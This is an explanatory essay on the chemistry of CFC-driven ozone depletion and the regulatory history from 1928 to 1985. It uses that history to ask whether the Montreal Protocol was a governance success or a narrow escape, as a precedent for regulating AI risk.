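# The ozone layer and AI risk: successful regulation or narrow escape

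## What the ozone layer does, and two ways to read its rescue

The ozone layer is the part of the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 35 km above the ground, where ozone gas absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. From the 1930s, manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), stable compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon that seemed harmless, in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift up to the ozone layer and destroy part of it. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica each southern spring, which was soon called the "ozone hole". Two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that set binding limits on CFCs and other ozone-depleting substances. They later tightened those limits into a phase-out, and the layer has begun to recover.

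People who agree on that outline still draw two quite different lessons from it.

### The success reading and the near-miss reading

On the success reading, the ozone case shows that global rules can restrict a useful technology in time. CFCs were profitable and effective, but governments agreed to limit them while scientists were still arguing over what had caused the hole, and decades before the worst of the damage would have arrived. Every country eventually joined the treaty. In November 2026 the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves it, put the share of ozone-depleting substances phased out at 99.5 per cent. Many people consider the protocol the most successful environmental treaty ever, according to the World Meteorological Organization bulletin *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

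People who favour the near-miss reading accept all of this but think the treaty came in time by luck, because the damage was slow and a few people happened to be looking. Industry had been releasing CFCs for more than forty years before anyone worked out where the gases ended up. Molina and Rowland relied on a detector that the English scientist James Lovelock had only recently developed and used to find CFCs throughout the world's air. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in its *Press release* (1995) on the Nobel Prize the two chemists shared with Paul Crutzen, wrote that they "had even underestimated the risk" and that international negotiations had no real urgency until the shock of 1985. The hole was, at least at times, far deeper than earlier calculations had suggested. If industry had based its products on bromine instead of chlorine, they would have destroyed far more ozone, far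 sooner.

The two views are compatible, since a treaty can work well and still come uncomfortably late. The disagreement is over which would happen again with another technology: the response once governments knew of the danger, or the accidents through which they learned of it.

This is why people who disagree about the risks of AI both cite the case. Few other precedents combine a technology in wide commercial use, a warning that rested at first on theory, companies with money at stake, a treaty that every country joined, and a result that instruments have tracked for decades. For someone who thinks governments can manage AI, the ozone case is a worked example. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, make the general form of that argument in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026).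 They hold that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do so for AI. The Montreal Protocol would fit well among their examples.

A more worried reader will notice that the binding limits followed a shock, the discovery of the ozone hole. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, warns that rapid progress towards global rules for AI may become politically feasible only in a crisis. Writers on AI use the term "warning shot" for an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future risk plain to the public and to governments. If the ozone hole was such an event, the treaty's success offers limited comfort, because nothing guarantees that AI would produce a warning shot early enough, or mild enough, to leave time to act. If governments would have agreed to the treaty without the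 hole, the optimists have the stronger argument. Which reading is right depends on the treaty's history, which requires some chemistry to understand.

### What ozone absorbs, and how scientists measure it

Ozone is a form of oxygen whose molecule has three atoms (O3), where ordinary oxygen has two (O2). The atmosphere holds very little of it, and about 90 per cent of that lies in the stratosphere, according to NOAA's *Twenty Questions and Answers*, a primer available from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. Sunlight makes it. Ultraviolet light splits an oxygen molecule into two atoms, and each atom then joins another oxygen molecule:

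O2 + ultraviolet light → O + O

O + O2 + M → O3 + M

M stands for any passing air molecule, usually nitrogen, that carries off the spare energy. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet wavelengths that ordinary oxygen lets through. The absorbed light splits the ozone, but the loose oxygen atom soon joins an oxygen molecule to form ozone again. This cycle turns the light into heat and hardly changes the amount of ozone overhead.

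The English physicist Sidney Chapman set out this scheme in 1930. Calculations based on it gave considerably more ozone than instruments measured, so other reactions had to be removing some. These reactions involve catalysts, substances that speed up a reaction without being used up. Crutzen showed in 1970 that nitrogen oxides, which originate largely with soil microbes, catalyze the destruction of ozone. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone then showed that free chlorine atoms do too. The amount of ozone therefore depends on the balance between steady production and loss, and a new catalyst shifts that balance.

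Ultraviolet light falls into three bands by wavelength. Oxygen and ozone absorb all of the shortest and most destructive band, UV-C, before it reaches the ground. Most of the longest, UV-A, gets through whatever the state of the ozone layer. UV-B lies between them, and ozone stops most of it. When ozone thins, almost all the extra ultraviolet light at the surface is UV-B.

UV-B does harm because DNA and proteins absorb it. In skin cells it bonds neighbouring units of the DNA strand together, and a cell that repairs this damage badly may become cancerous. Years of exposure also help cause cataracts, a clouding of the eye's lens. The Ozone Secretariat counts crop damage among the chief risks too, because UV-B stunts growth and lowers yields in sensitive plants. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025), a report from the Institute for Governance and Sustainable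 Development (IGSD), adds weaker immune systems, harm to ecosystems on land and in water, and the decay of building materials. These are the effects of a thinner ozone layer. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences wrote that without any layer, animals and plants could not exist, at least on land.

Ozone is usually measured as the total amount in a column of air from the ground to the top of the atmosphere. If all the ozone in such a column were brought to ground-level pressure at 0 °C, it would form a layer about 3 mm thick. One Dobson unit is a hundredth of a millimetre of that layer, so a fairly typical reading is 300 units. The unit is named after Gordon Dobson, the Oxford physicist who built the standard instrument in the 1920s. By convention, the ozone hole is the area over Antarctica where the reading falls below 220 units. NOAA (2026) reported that the lowest value at the South Pole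 in 2026 was 105 units, on 17 October, equivalent to a layer about 1 mm thick.

### How one chlorine atom destroys many ozone molecules

A chlorine atom loose in the ozone layer goes through two reactions, one after the other:

Cl + O3 → ClO + O2

ClO + O → Cl + O2

In the first, the chlorine atom pulls one oxygen atom off an ozone molecule. What remains is ordinary oxygen and a molecule of chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, the chlorine monoxide meets a free oxygen atom. Two oxygen atoms bind to each other more strongly than either binds to chlorine, so they pair off as O2 and leave the chlorine atom alone again, just as it began. Adding the two lines and cancelling whatever appears on both sides gives the net result, in which there is no chlorine at all:

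O3 + O → O2 + O2

Chlorine thus catalyzes the destruction of ozone. The same atom can react with another ozone molecule immediately, and according to NOAA it takes part in many such cycles. At middle latitudes, each chlorine atom destroys thousands of ozone molecules.

The cycle does somewhat more damage than the net reaction suggests, because the free oxygen atom in the second step would probably have joined an oxygen molecule to make new ozone. Each turn of the cycle therefore destroys one ozone molecule and usually prevents another from forming. Ultraviolet light produces the free atoms by splitting ozone and oxygen, so this cycle matters most in the tropics and at middle latitudes, where NOAA notes that light is most intense. Over Antarctica, reactions on the surface of cloud particles make the loss far more severe.

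Catalysis also explains how so little chlorine could matter. Even at its peak in the 1990s, chlorine from all sources made up less than four parts per billion of the air. Ozone in the middle of the layer reaches several parts per million, more than a thousand times as much. If each chlorine atom could destroy only one ozone molecule, CFCs would have made no noticeable difference.

A chlorine atom eventually reacts with another gas, such as methane, and forms a reservoir gas, which does not destroy ozone. Further reactions can release the chlorine again. The process ends only when air currents carry these compounds back down to the lowest part of the atmosphere, where, as NOAA describes, rain and snow remove them.

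Bromine atoms also destroy ozone, and they do it faster than chlorine atoms. Most of the bromine that industry added to the stratosphere came from methyl bromide, a fumigant, and from halons, which are related to CFCs and were used mainly to put out fires.

### Why such safe gases reached the stratosphere, and why they stay

CFCs do not burn, and in ordinary use they do not poison anyone, because the molecules react with almost nothing. Before 1974, this inertness also seemed to make them ideal for the environment.

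Most gases that people release do not last long in the lower atmosphere. Rain dissolves some of them, sunlight breaks others apart, and many react with hydroxyl (OH), a short-lived fragment of a water molecule. CFCs hardly dissolve in water and do not react with hydroxyl, and oxygen and ozone higher up absorb the ultraviolet light that could break them apart. They therefore accumulate, mix around the globe and, over several years, rise with the slow circulation of the air into the stratosphere, where the light is strong enough to knock chlorine atoms off them. The stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also let them carry chlorine to the stratosphere, where it could do great harm. A less stable gas would have broken down near the ground, and rain would have washed out most of its chlorine.

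It also makes them very slow to disappear. NOAA gives an atmospheric lifetime of about 50 years for CFC-11 and about 100 years for CFC-12, the two most abundant CFCs in the air. The fraction of a release that remains after t years is e^(−t/τ), where τ is the lifetime, so about 37 per cent is left after one lifetime. About two thirds of the CFC-12 released in 1987, the year of the treaty, was still in the air in 2026, as was a little under half of the CFC-11.

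A simple budget shows what this means for policy. If B is the amount of a gas in the atmosphere and E is the amount emitted each year, then

yearly change in B = E − B/τ

The atmosphere loses only about 1 per cent of its CFC-12 each year. As long as emissions exceed that amount, the concentration keeps growing, even if emissions are well below their former peak. Old refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foams also go on leaking CFCs after production stops. Developed countries had to end CFC production by January 1996, apart from a few exempted uses, and developing countries by January 2010. The concentration of CFC-11 peaked in 1994, but that of CFC-12 kept rising until 2002.

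The ozone layer is recovering slowly because ozone-depleting substances take decades to clear from the air. According to the WMO, their level in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to where it was before the hole. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that Antarctic ozone would return to its 1980 value around 2066, nearly eighty years after the treaty, and only if countries kept their policies in place. Until then, unusual weather is enough to produce a very large hole. A powerful polar vortex, the ring of winds that circles Antarctica in winter and spring, made the 2026 hole the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. Paul Newman, a longtime leader of NASA's ozone research, told NOAA that it could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting substances had still been at their peak.

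This delay matters for both readings. It adds to the achievement of the governments that signed in 1987, since they accepted immediate costs for benefits that would mostly arrive decades later. It also makes late discovery more harmful, because by the time anyone could see the hole, the air already held enough chlorine for several more decades of damage.

### Main dates

- **1928:** Chemists working for General Motors develop CFCs as a safer refrigerant.
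- **1974:** Molina and Rowland publish their warning in the journal *Nature*.
- **1978:** The United States bans CFCs in most spray cans.
- **1985:** Governments sign the Vienna Convention, a framework treaty with no limits on production; two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues report the ozone hole.
- **1987:** Governments adopt the Montreal Protocol on 16 September.
- **1996:** The ban on CFC production takes effect in developed countries.
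- **2010:** The ban takes effect in developing countries.
- **2026:** Meeting in Kigali, the treaty's parties agree on US$695 million to help developing countries comply in 2027–2029.

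## 1928 to 1978: A useful product, a theoretical warning and the first bans

Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia, methyl chloride and sulphur dioxide, which were toxic, flammable or both (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021, *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*). In 1928 Thomas Midgley, Albert Henne and Robert McNary, who worked for General Motors and its refrigerator division, Frigidaire, identified CFCs as a replacement. The Belgian scientist Frédéric Swarts had first made these molecules in the 1890s. According to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018), General Motors patented the whole family of CFCs within a year and worked out with the chemical company DuPont how to manufacture them.

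Spray cans came later, after researchers at the US Department of Agriculture found during the Second World War that insecticides worked much better as a fine mist. CFC-11 and CFC-12 became the standard propellants once manufacturers had low-pressure valves and nozzles. *Fluorocarbons and the Environment* (1975), by the US government's Federal Task Force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere (IMOS), gives this history and the best figures on the trade. In 1973 producers outside the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe made 1.7 billion pounds of the two gases (about 780,000 tonnes), roughly six times as much as in 1960. The United States made and used about half of it.

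By then CFCs and their close relatives were in many products. DuPont's catalogue offered one compound for dispensing whipped cream and another for cleaning missile guidance systems. Others cooled cars and office buildings or made the bubbles in plastic foam. The largest use was in spray cans. Americans bought about three billion cans a year, more than half of them with CFC propellants, and most of the propellant that escaped came from hair products, deodorants and antiperspirants. Industry estimated that more than a million American jobs had some connection with these gases, although only about 4,000 people made them.

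### Lovelock's measurements and the dispute over aircraft

James Lovelock's detector was extremely sensitive to CFC-11. He found the gas whenever he tested the air near his home in western Ireland. In 1971 he took the instrument on the research ship *Shackleton* from England to Antarctica, and every sample contained the gas. Rowland (1995) recalled in his *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry* that the atmosphere held roughly as much CFC-11 as had ever been made.

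Lovelock did not think this mattered. When he published the results in 1973, he wrote that the compounds posed "no conceivable hazard" (quoted in the Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved*). Others who had looked at the question agreed. The gases were present at less than one part per billion, and people could breathe them safely. DuPont was more cautious. In 1972 it invited other producers to a meeting on where the gases went, and 19 companies eventually formed a panel to fund research. But DuPont's invitation asked about effects on plants and animals. The people who knew most about CFCs had the crucial fact that nearly all of the gas was still in the air, but they were not looking at the stratosphere.

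Researchers studying the stratosphere were worried about aircraft. Paul Crutzen had shown that nitrogen oxides destroy ozone. He had also worked out that they reach the stratosphere when nitrous oxide, an inert gas from soils and oceans, drifts up and breaks apart. In 1971 Harold Johnston, a chemist at Berkeley, warned that exhaust from a planned fleet of supersonic airliners would put nitrogen oxides directly into the ozone layer.

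Andersen and colleagues give this research some of the credit for ending American plans for such a fleet, but the timing makes that doubtful. Johnston told Physics Today, for *Nobel Chemistry Prize Gives a Stratospheric Boost to Atmospheric Scientists* (1995), that Congress had already ruled against the aircraft by the time he finished his study. Still, the dispute gave scientists measured reaction rates and models of how air mixes upwards, and it led a number of them to take the problem seriously. When Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone worked out the chlorine reactions, they were thinking of chlorine from volcanoes and the exhaust of the future space shuttle, and had not connected it with CFCs.

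F. Sherwood Rowland, a specialist in radioactive tracers, made that connection. He heard of Lovelock's findings at a meeting in Florida in January 1972 and wondered what would eventually happen to the gas. The US Atomic Energy Commission let him spend part of his existing grant on the question. Mario Molina joined his laboratory in 1973 and chose the question from a list of possible projects. Neither had much experience of atmospheric chemistry.

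### The argument of 1974

Molina and Rowland began by ruling out every process that might quickly remove CFCs from the air. Rain, oxidation and sunlight near the ground did not remove them. The few measurements available suggested that the sea was not absorbing much either, because surface water and air were already in balance.

The stratosphere was the remaining place where CFCs could break down. Oxygen and ozone block most of the ultraviolet light that can split a CFC molecule, but they absorb less strongly between about 175 and 220 nanometres, and light at these wavelengths reaches down to altitudes of 20 to 40 km. Molina and Rowland measured how strongly CFCs absorb this light, combined the result with estimates of how fast air mixes upwards, and calculated that an average molecule would last between 40 and 150 years.

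Such long lifetimes meant that most of the build-up was still to come. In the budget set out earlier, the amount in the air stops growing when losses equal emissions, that is, when

B = E × τ

In 1974 the atmosphere held about five years' worth of production, or 5E. With τ between 40 and 150 years, the amount would eventually be 8 to 30 times larger, even if production never grew. Molina and Rowland gave a range of 10 to 30.

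They next asked what the freed chlorine would do. At an altitude of 30 km, a chlorine atom is about a thousand times more likely to react with ozone than with methane, which is why the catalytic cycle described earlier can repeat so often.

At 1972 production rates, CFCs would eventually release about 50 million chlorine atoms per second above each square centimetre of the Earth's surface. In the dispute over supersonic aircraft, other scientists had calculated that aircraft releasing nitrogen oxides at that rate would destroy 6 per cent of the ozone. Chlorine would probably destroy more, because chlorine monoxide reacts with oxygen atoms six times as fast as nitrogen dioxide does. Molina and Rowland soon estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy 7 to 13 per cent of the ozone if production stayed at its 1974 level.

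Finally, they argued that any visible ozone loss would keep growing for some time after governments acted, because CFCs already released would still be rising into the stratosphere. Waiting for visible loss as proof would therefore lead to much more damage.

They also acknowledged that their calculations covered only reactions between gases, because almost nothing was known about how chlorine behaves on the surface of particles. Reactions on those surfaces later turned out to matter most over Antarctica.

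### A loss too small to see

Nobody had observed any loss of ozone caused by CFCs. The IMOS task force estimated that past emissions had removed between 0.5 and 1 per cent of the ozone layer, perhaps 2 per cent. Natural variation was large enough to hide such a loss. Ozone over the northern hemisphere had apparently risen by 5 to 10 per cent between 1955 and 1970, then fallen by 1 or 2 per cent. The task force judged that average ozone would have to fall by 5 to 10 per cent and stay down for several years before anyone could confidently blame human activity.

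Scientists could test other parts of the theory. In 1975 two groups sent containers up on balloons to collect air from the stratosphere. The amount of CFC-11 fell with altitude almost exactly as Molina and Rowland had calculated the year before, which showed that the gas reached the stratosphere and that sunlight destroyed it there. The predicted scale of ozone loss from the released chlorine still rested on calculation.

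### Industry, the Academy and the shoppers

*Nature* published the paper in June 1974, but it attracted little notice until September, when the two chemists told an American Chemical Society meeting that industry should stop releasing CFCs. In *The CFC-Ozone Puzzle*, Rowland and Molina (2001) recalled that spray cans caught the press's attention because people could see that they were polluting the planet by pressing a button. When Rowland's wife threw out the 15 cans in their home, he thought of the 6 billion still to go.

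Much of the industry fought back. Stephen Andersen and colleagues describe newspaper advertisements that questioned the science, blacklisting, and a suggestion in the trade magazine *Aerosol Age* that the chemists were Soviet agents. Andersen later co-chaired the treaty's technology panel and is hardly neutral, but their article also reports that CFC producers eventually funded at least US$20 million of research at universities and government laboratories.

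The industry was also divided. In June 1975 Johnson Wax, the fifth-largest American maker of spray cans, announced that it would stop using CFCs, and Oregon became the first state to ban them in sprays, according to *Additional Dates of Interest*, a timeline from the New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT). Johnson Wax switched to hydrocarbon propellants and advertised the change. Gillette and others soon introduced alternatives too.

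Shoppers reacted before federal regulators did. Worldwide use of CFCs had been growing by about 10 per cent a year, but it fell by about 15 per cent from 1974 to 1975, according to *Aerosol Sprays* in the magazine Resources. All of that fall was in the United States, which implies that American use dropped by roughly 30 per cent. Resources attributed the fall to bad publicity, which is probably most of the explanation but perhaps not all of it. Industry reported that spray-can sales had already slipped in 1974, and the task force could not tell how much of that was due to the weak economy or a saturated market.

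In June 1975 the task force called CFC emissions "a legitimate cause for concern". It recommended restrictions that could take effect by January 1978, if an ongoing National Academy of Sciences study confirmed this assessment.

Molina and Rowland had assumed that chlorine nitrate, a compound that temporarily locks up both chlorine and nitrogen dioxide, would be too scarce to matter. Early in 1976 they realised that it might last much longer than they had thought. The Academy delayed its answer, withdrawing a nearly finished report to redo the calculations. The new calculations cut the predicted ozone loss almost in half.

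The Academy published two volumes that September, which Rowland summed up as "yes" and "but". If emissions continued at the 1973 rate, the Academy expected ozone to fall eventually by about 7 per cent, with a likely range of 2 to 20 per cent. It expected half of that loss within about 50 years. But its committee on policy advised waiting up to two years for better data, according to Physics Today's *Academy delays decision on fluorocarbon regulation* (1976).

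The case for waiting was that, by the committee's calculation, halving world emissions in 1979 instead of 1977 would change ozone at any later date by no more than a sixth of 1 per cent. That argument is reasonable if the models include all the important chemistry. The Academy warned that its range made no allowance for reactions nobody had yet recognised, and the same caveat applies to its estimate of the effect of delay.

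Federal agencies acted without waiting the two years. Within about a week the task force unanimously urged them to start drafting rules, and in October the Food and Drug Administration proposed a ban on CFCs in hairsprays, deodorants and antiperspirants. In November the Consumer Product Safety Commission granted a petition from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, for a ban on CFC sprays in household products. The commission had turned the group down in July 1975 for lack of evidence. Since then the Academy had endorsed the theory, although no one had measured any loss of ozone in that time.

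### What the 1978 ban covered

In 1978 the two agencies and the Environmental Protection Agency banned CFC propellants except in essential uses, such as some medical sprays. The ban did not cover refrigeration, air conditioning, foams or solvents. The figures below are industry estimates of American consumption of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1973. The consulting firm Arthur D. Little compiled them, and the task force published them. The substitutes are those that the task force or Willi and colleagues considered available or nearly available in the mid-1970s.

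| Use | Million pounds, 1973 | Substitutes | 1978 ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spray cans | 507 | Hydrocarbons, hand pumps, roll-ons | Yes, except essential uses |
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | 190 | HCFC-22, a less harmful relative, but only in redesigned equipment | No |
| Foams | 78 | Other blowing agents for some foams | No |

American spray cans accounted for about two thirds of the country's CFC use and roughly a third of the world's. They were also by far the easiest use to give up. Hydrocarbon propellants were cheaper than CFCs, though flammable, and a roll-on deodorant needs no propellant at all. Refrigerator makers, by contrast, said they had no suitable alternative for most of their equipment. Sprays were also easier to regulate, because in 1975 federal agencies had authority over most consumer sprays but not over car air conditioners or industrial cooling.

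Willi and colleagues think governments could have gone further immediately. They estimate that from 1975 existing technology could have replaced 97 per cent of the CFCs in sprays worldwide and nearly all of those in soft foams, and that better servicing of equipment would have reduced CFC use further. Their argument relies a good deal on hindsight, because some of the methods they cite, such as machines for recycling the refrigerant in car air conditioners, reached the market only around 1990. They accept that the slower path was not unreasonable given what people knew at the time.

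The American ban is stronger evidence for successful regulation than it may look. The government outlawed the main use of a profitable product based on laboratory measurements and a model, seven years before anyone reported an ozone hole. But the ban cost little, because many customers had already left and most American manufacturers had changed their products before the rules took effect. It is therefore a poor guide to whether a government would have acted on the same evidence against refrigeration, where the costs were much higher.

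Cheap substitutes were not enough by themselves either. Canada and Sweden restricted CFC sprays too, and accounts differ on whether the Netherlands and other Scandinavian countries did. Most of Europe and Japan did not, although they had the same theory and could buy the same propellants. Andersen and colleagues note that European spray makers kept denying that alternatives existed while the European sprays sold in America contained no CFCs. The clearest difference was public pressure, since consumers in the countries that acted had already begun to boycott the cans. CFC use in refrigerators, foams and solvents faced no comparable boycott and continued to grow.

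## 1978 to 1985: Why regulation stalled

World production of CFCs fell for several years after the campaign against spray cans, and the decline made further rules seem less urgent. The table shows the main manufacturers' output in thousands of tonnes, from AFEAS's *Annual Global Fluorocarbon Production*, an industry compilation. Yearly figures for CFC-113, a solvent used largely by the electronics industry, begin in 1980.

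| Year | CFC-11 and CFC-12 | CFC-113 |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 813 | – |
| 1975 | 695 | – |
| 1976 | 751 | – |
| 1977 | 703 | – |
| 1978 | 681 | – |
| 1979 | 647 | – |
| 1980 | 640 | 104 |
| 1981 | 638 | 109 |
| 1982 | 599 | 113 |
| 1983 | 647 | 133 |
| 1984 | 694 | 171 |
| 1985 | 703 | 187 |

Output of the two main gases fell by 26 per cent from 1974 to 1982, then rose by 17 per cent in three years. By 1987 it was almost back at its 1974 peak.

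These figures leave out the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1982) adds an estimate for them, which reduces the fall between 1974 and 1981 from 21 per cent to 11. The estimate is weak because the association assumed that output had kept growing at 18 per cent a year, the rate Soviet publications had shown for 1968 to 1975.

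The association also broke down its members' sales by use. The next table adds together CFC-11 and CFC-12, again in thousands of tonnes.

| Use | 1976 | 1981 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spray cans | 432 | 222 | −49% |
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | 155 | 195 | +26% |
| Foams | 112 | 185 | +66% |
| Other | 52 | 37 | −29% |

By 1981, growth in refrigeration and foams had offset a little over half of the fall in sprays. Sales for rigid insulating foam alone had doubled. A spray can releases its gas within months, but a refrigerator or a foam panel holds it for years, so this shift also postponed emissions. The association estimated that products in use held about 1.6 million tonnes of the two gases at the end of 1981, about 50% more than in 1974.

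### Why the predicted loss kept changing

In November 1979 the National Academy of Sciences raised its 1976 estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 7 per cent to 16.5 per cent, and expected half of that loss within 30 years. It cut the estimate to between 5 and 9 per cent in March 1982, and to between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984. Some officials had distrusted such estimates even when they were high. According to a British government study described in *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980), scientists understood too little for the estimates to mean much.

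A group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California recalculated one standard case about once a year, always assuming CFC emissions at the 1974 rate but using the latest chemistry. According to *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*, a chapter by Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues in an international assessment, the predicted ozone loss was 14 per cent in the 1975 calculation, 7 per cent in 1977, 19 per cent in 1979, 5 per cent in 1981, 4 per cent in 1984 and 7 per cent in 1985.

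The reactions of chlorine with ozone had little to do with these swings. Most of the change came from new laboratory measurements of the reactions that control hydroxyl, which has opposite effects on two of the catalysts that destroy ozone:

OH + HCl → Cl + H2O

OH + NO2 + M → HNO3 + M

Hydroxyl frees chlorine from hydrochloric acid, a reservoir gas, and locks nitrogen dioxide into nitric acid. A model with more hydroxyl at about 25 km therefore predicts more ozone loss from CFCs and less from nitrogen oxides. Scientists lacked good measurements of hydroxyl at that height, so they had to calculate it from reaction rates, and each revision of the rates changed the predicted ozone loss.

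The laboratory's other standard case, a large fleet of supersonic aircraft, supports this explanation. Its predicted effect changed from a 10 per cent loss of ozone in 1974 to a 4 per cent gain in 1978, and then to a 12 per cent loss in 1984. From 1977, the prediction for aircraft tended to improve when the one for CFCs got worse.

Models also began to include other gases. Methane and carbon dioxide were increasing, and both tend to offset ozone loss. In some calculations, the total amount of ozone rose even while CFC emissions continued.

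A small loss of total ozone could still include a large loss at one height. Models in the 1985 assessment that predicted a total loss of 5 to 7 per cent at 1980 emission rates also predicted that ozone at 40 km would fall by more than 60 per cent. The total would fall much less because there is little ozone at that height, and because thinning it lets more ultraviolet light reach the air below, where the light makes new ozone.

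The estimates were also very uncertain, and they assumed that emissions would not grow. Richard Stolarski, who had helped work out the chlorine reactions, and a colleague named Douglass ran a NASA model 329 times, each time picking the reaction rates at random from within their known margins of error. At 1985 emission rates, the average ozone loss was 6.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points, so the loss could plausibly be almost nothing or nearly 12 per cent. At three and a half times those emissions, the average loss was 31 per cent, give or take 17.

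Emissions growing by 3 per cent a year, the fastest rate in the assessment's scenarios, would reach that level in about 42 years. Production of the two main gases had been growing by more than 5 per cent a year since 1982. The Academy's figure of 2 to 4 per cent was reasonable if emissions stayed constant, but by 1984 that was no longer likely.

The NASA model's range was wide, but it covered only the reactions in the model. Johnston and colleagues left out reactions on particles in the lower stratosphere, which they listed as potentially important but unproven.

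### The American cap of 1980

The high estimate of 1979 soon led the United States to plan a limit on its CFC production. On 15 April 1980 Barbara Blum, deputy head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), told a meeting in Oslo that the country would propose holding production to the 1979 level, about 250,000 tonnes. *Statement at International Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons* (Blum, 1980) cites the Academy's forecast that 16 per cent of ozone would be lost even if world emissions did not rise above their 1977 level, which would let in 44 per cent more harmful ultraviolet light. Blum acknowledged that no country could solve the problem alone, and the American limit would have covered less than a third of world production.

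The EPA followed with a formal notice on 7 October. The agency leaned towards marketable permits, under which the government sets the total amount of CFCs allowed and companies trade shares of it, so that those who can give up CFCs cheaply do so first. Economists had discussed this method at length, but *Ozone depletion revisited*, an article in the magazine *Regulation*, described it as still untested.

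The cap would have been fairly cheap for the country as a whole. In *Economic Impact Assessment of a Chlorofluorocarbon Production Cap*, a study from the research organization RAND, Palmer and Quinn (1981) estimated that freezing production at the 1980 level would cost at most $342 million over the decade, or $275 million if users economized early. But the cap would also have moved wealth from companies that used CFCs, and from their customers, to other parts of the economy. It would have made CFCs scarcer and therefore more expensive, and companies would have paid the higher price on every kilogram they still bought. This gave a great many firms a reason to object.

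In 1980 DuPont helped set up the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which brought together producers and users to resist the EPA's plan, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). Small businesses received particular attention, and NJIT lists July 1981 hearings in Washington on protecting them.

DuPont later argued, in a position statement of September 1986, that delay would do no harm because any loss of ozone would be gradual, research would answer the main questions fairly soon, and world production was not growing. The claim about production was true until 1982 but not afterwards. The company had also pointed out in 1979 that nobody had detected any ozone loss, a remark that Greenpeace's hostile case study *Du Pont* presents as denial. The remark was accurate but not very reassuring, because natural variation could have hidden a loss of several per cent.

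It is hard to tell how much the lobbying mattered. Maxwell and Briscoe think it was hardly necessary, because the public had lost interest once CFCs disappeared from American sprays. Lieberman (1998) disagrees with them about the Montreal Protocol, attacking it in *Doomsday Déjà Vu*, a paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, but likewise writes that the issue lost the media's attention as the estimates became more modest.

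The order of events suggests that the election mattered most at first. Ronald Reagan won the presidency four weeks after the EPA's notice, and his administration had little sympathy for wider rules. The agency let the proposal lapse. The Academy's lower estimate appeared only in March 1982, though Livermore's estimates had already fallen by 1981. The falling estimates therefore better explain why the proposal was not revived than why it lapsed. The administration might have dropped it even if the Academy had kept its estimate at 16.5 per cent.

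### DuPont stops looking for substitutes

DuPont began searching for substitutes in the mid-1970s and published its findings in 1980. Several compounds were safe enough for the ozone layer and had the right physical properties for some uses. The company already made one of them, HCFC-22, in large quantities. Maxwell and Briscoe are more pessimistic, writing that all the replacements were either too toxic or too expensive. DuPont withdrew funding from the programme in the early 1980s.

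Greenpeace attributes the halt to Reagan taking office, whereas DuPont executives said customers would never pay more for a substitute while CFCs remained on sale. These explanations are compatible, because a substitute that cost several times as much as a CFC would sell only if governments restricted the CFC, and after 1980 no one expected the American government to do so soon. DuPont wrote in 1986 that neither the market nor regulation had provided the necessary incentive, and that with one it could have introduced alternatives in volume in about five years.

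Companies had not developed proven substitutes for refrigerants, mainly because regulators had not limited the existing ones. The lack of substitutes was in turn a strong argument against imposing limits.

### Two proposals that suited their authors

The European Community had adopted its own limits. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 26 March 1980 concerning chlorofluorocarbons in the environment* (1980) required member states to prevent any increase in the capacity to produce CFC-11 and CFC-12. They also had to cut the use of these gases in sprays by 30 per cent from the 1976 level by the end of 1981.

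Neither requirement was strict. Figures that producers supplied for the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(1985)644* (1985) show that spray use had already fallen by 23 per cent by 1979, before the decision. The reduction reached 34 per cent in 1981 and only 35 per cent in 1984. The limit on capacity was looser still, because a factory running below its maximum can increase output without adding capacity. European producers sold about 328,000 tonnes of the two gases in 1976 and 289,000 in 1982. Unless they had closed plants since 1976, they could have raised sales by at least 13 per cent without building anything.

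When governments began to negotiate a treaty, the Community proposed a similar cap on capacity for all countries. The United States, Canada, Finland, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, called the Toronto Group after a 1984 meeting there, wanted a worldwide ban on CFCs in non-essential sprays. The American position had changed since Oslo, where Blum had announced a ceiling on production itself.

Each side wanted the other's industry to bear the burden of regulation. The United States already had a spray ban, so a worldwide ban would cost American industry nothing but would hurt European companies, which in 1984 still sold 53 per cent of their CFC-11 and CFC-12 within the Community for use in sprays. American producers had reason to resent these sales. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that the American ban had lost them about 20 per cent of the world market and left them with idle plant and flat prices,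 while Britain's ICI and France's Atochem went on supplying spray makers.

A cap on capacity would have let the Europeans keep that business and expand abroad. The Community's exports of the two gases rose by 24 per cent between 1976 and 1984, while sales at home fell by 11 per cent.

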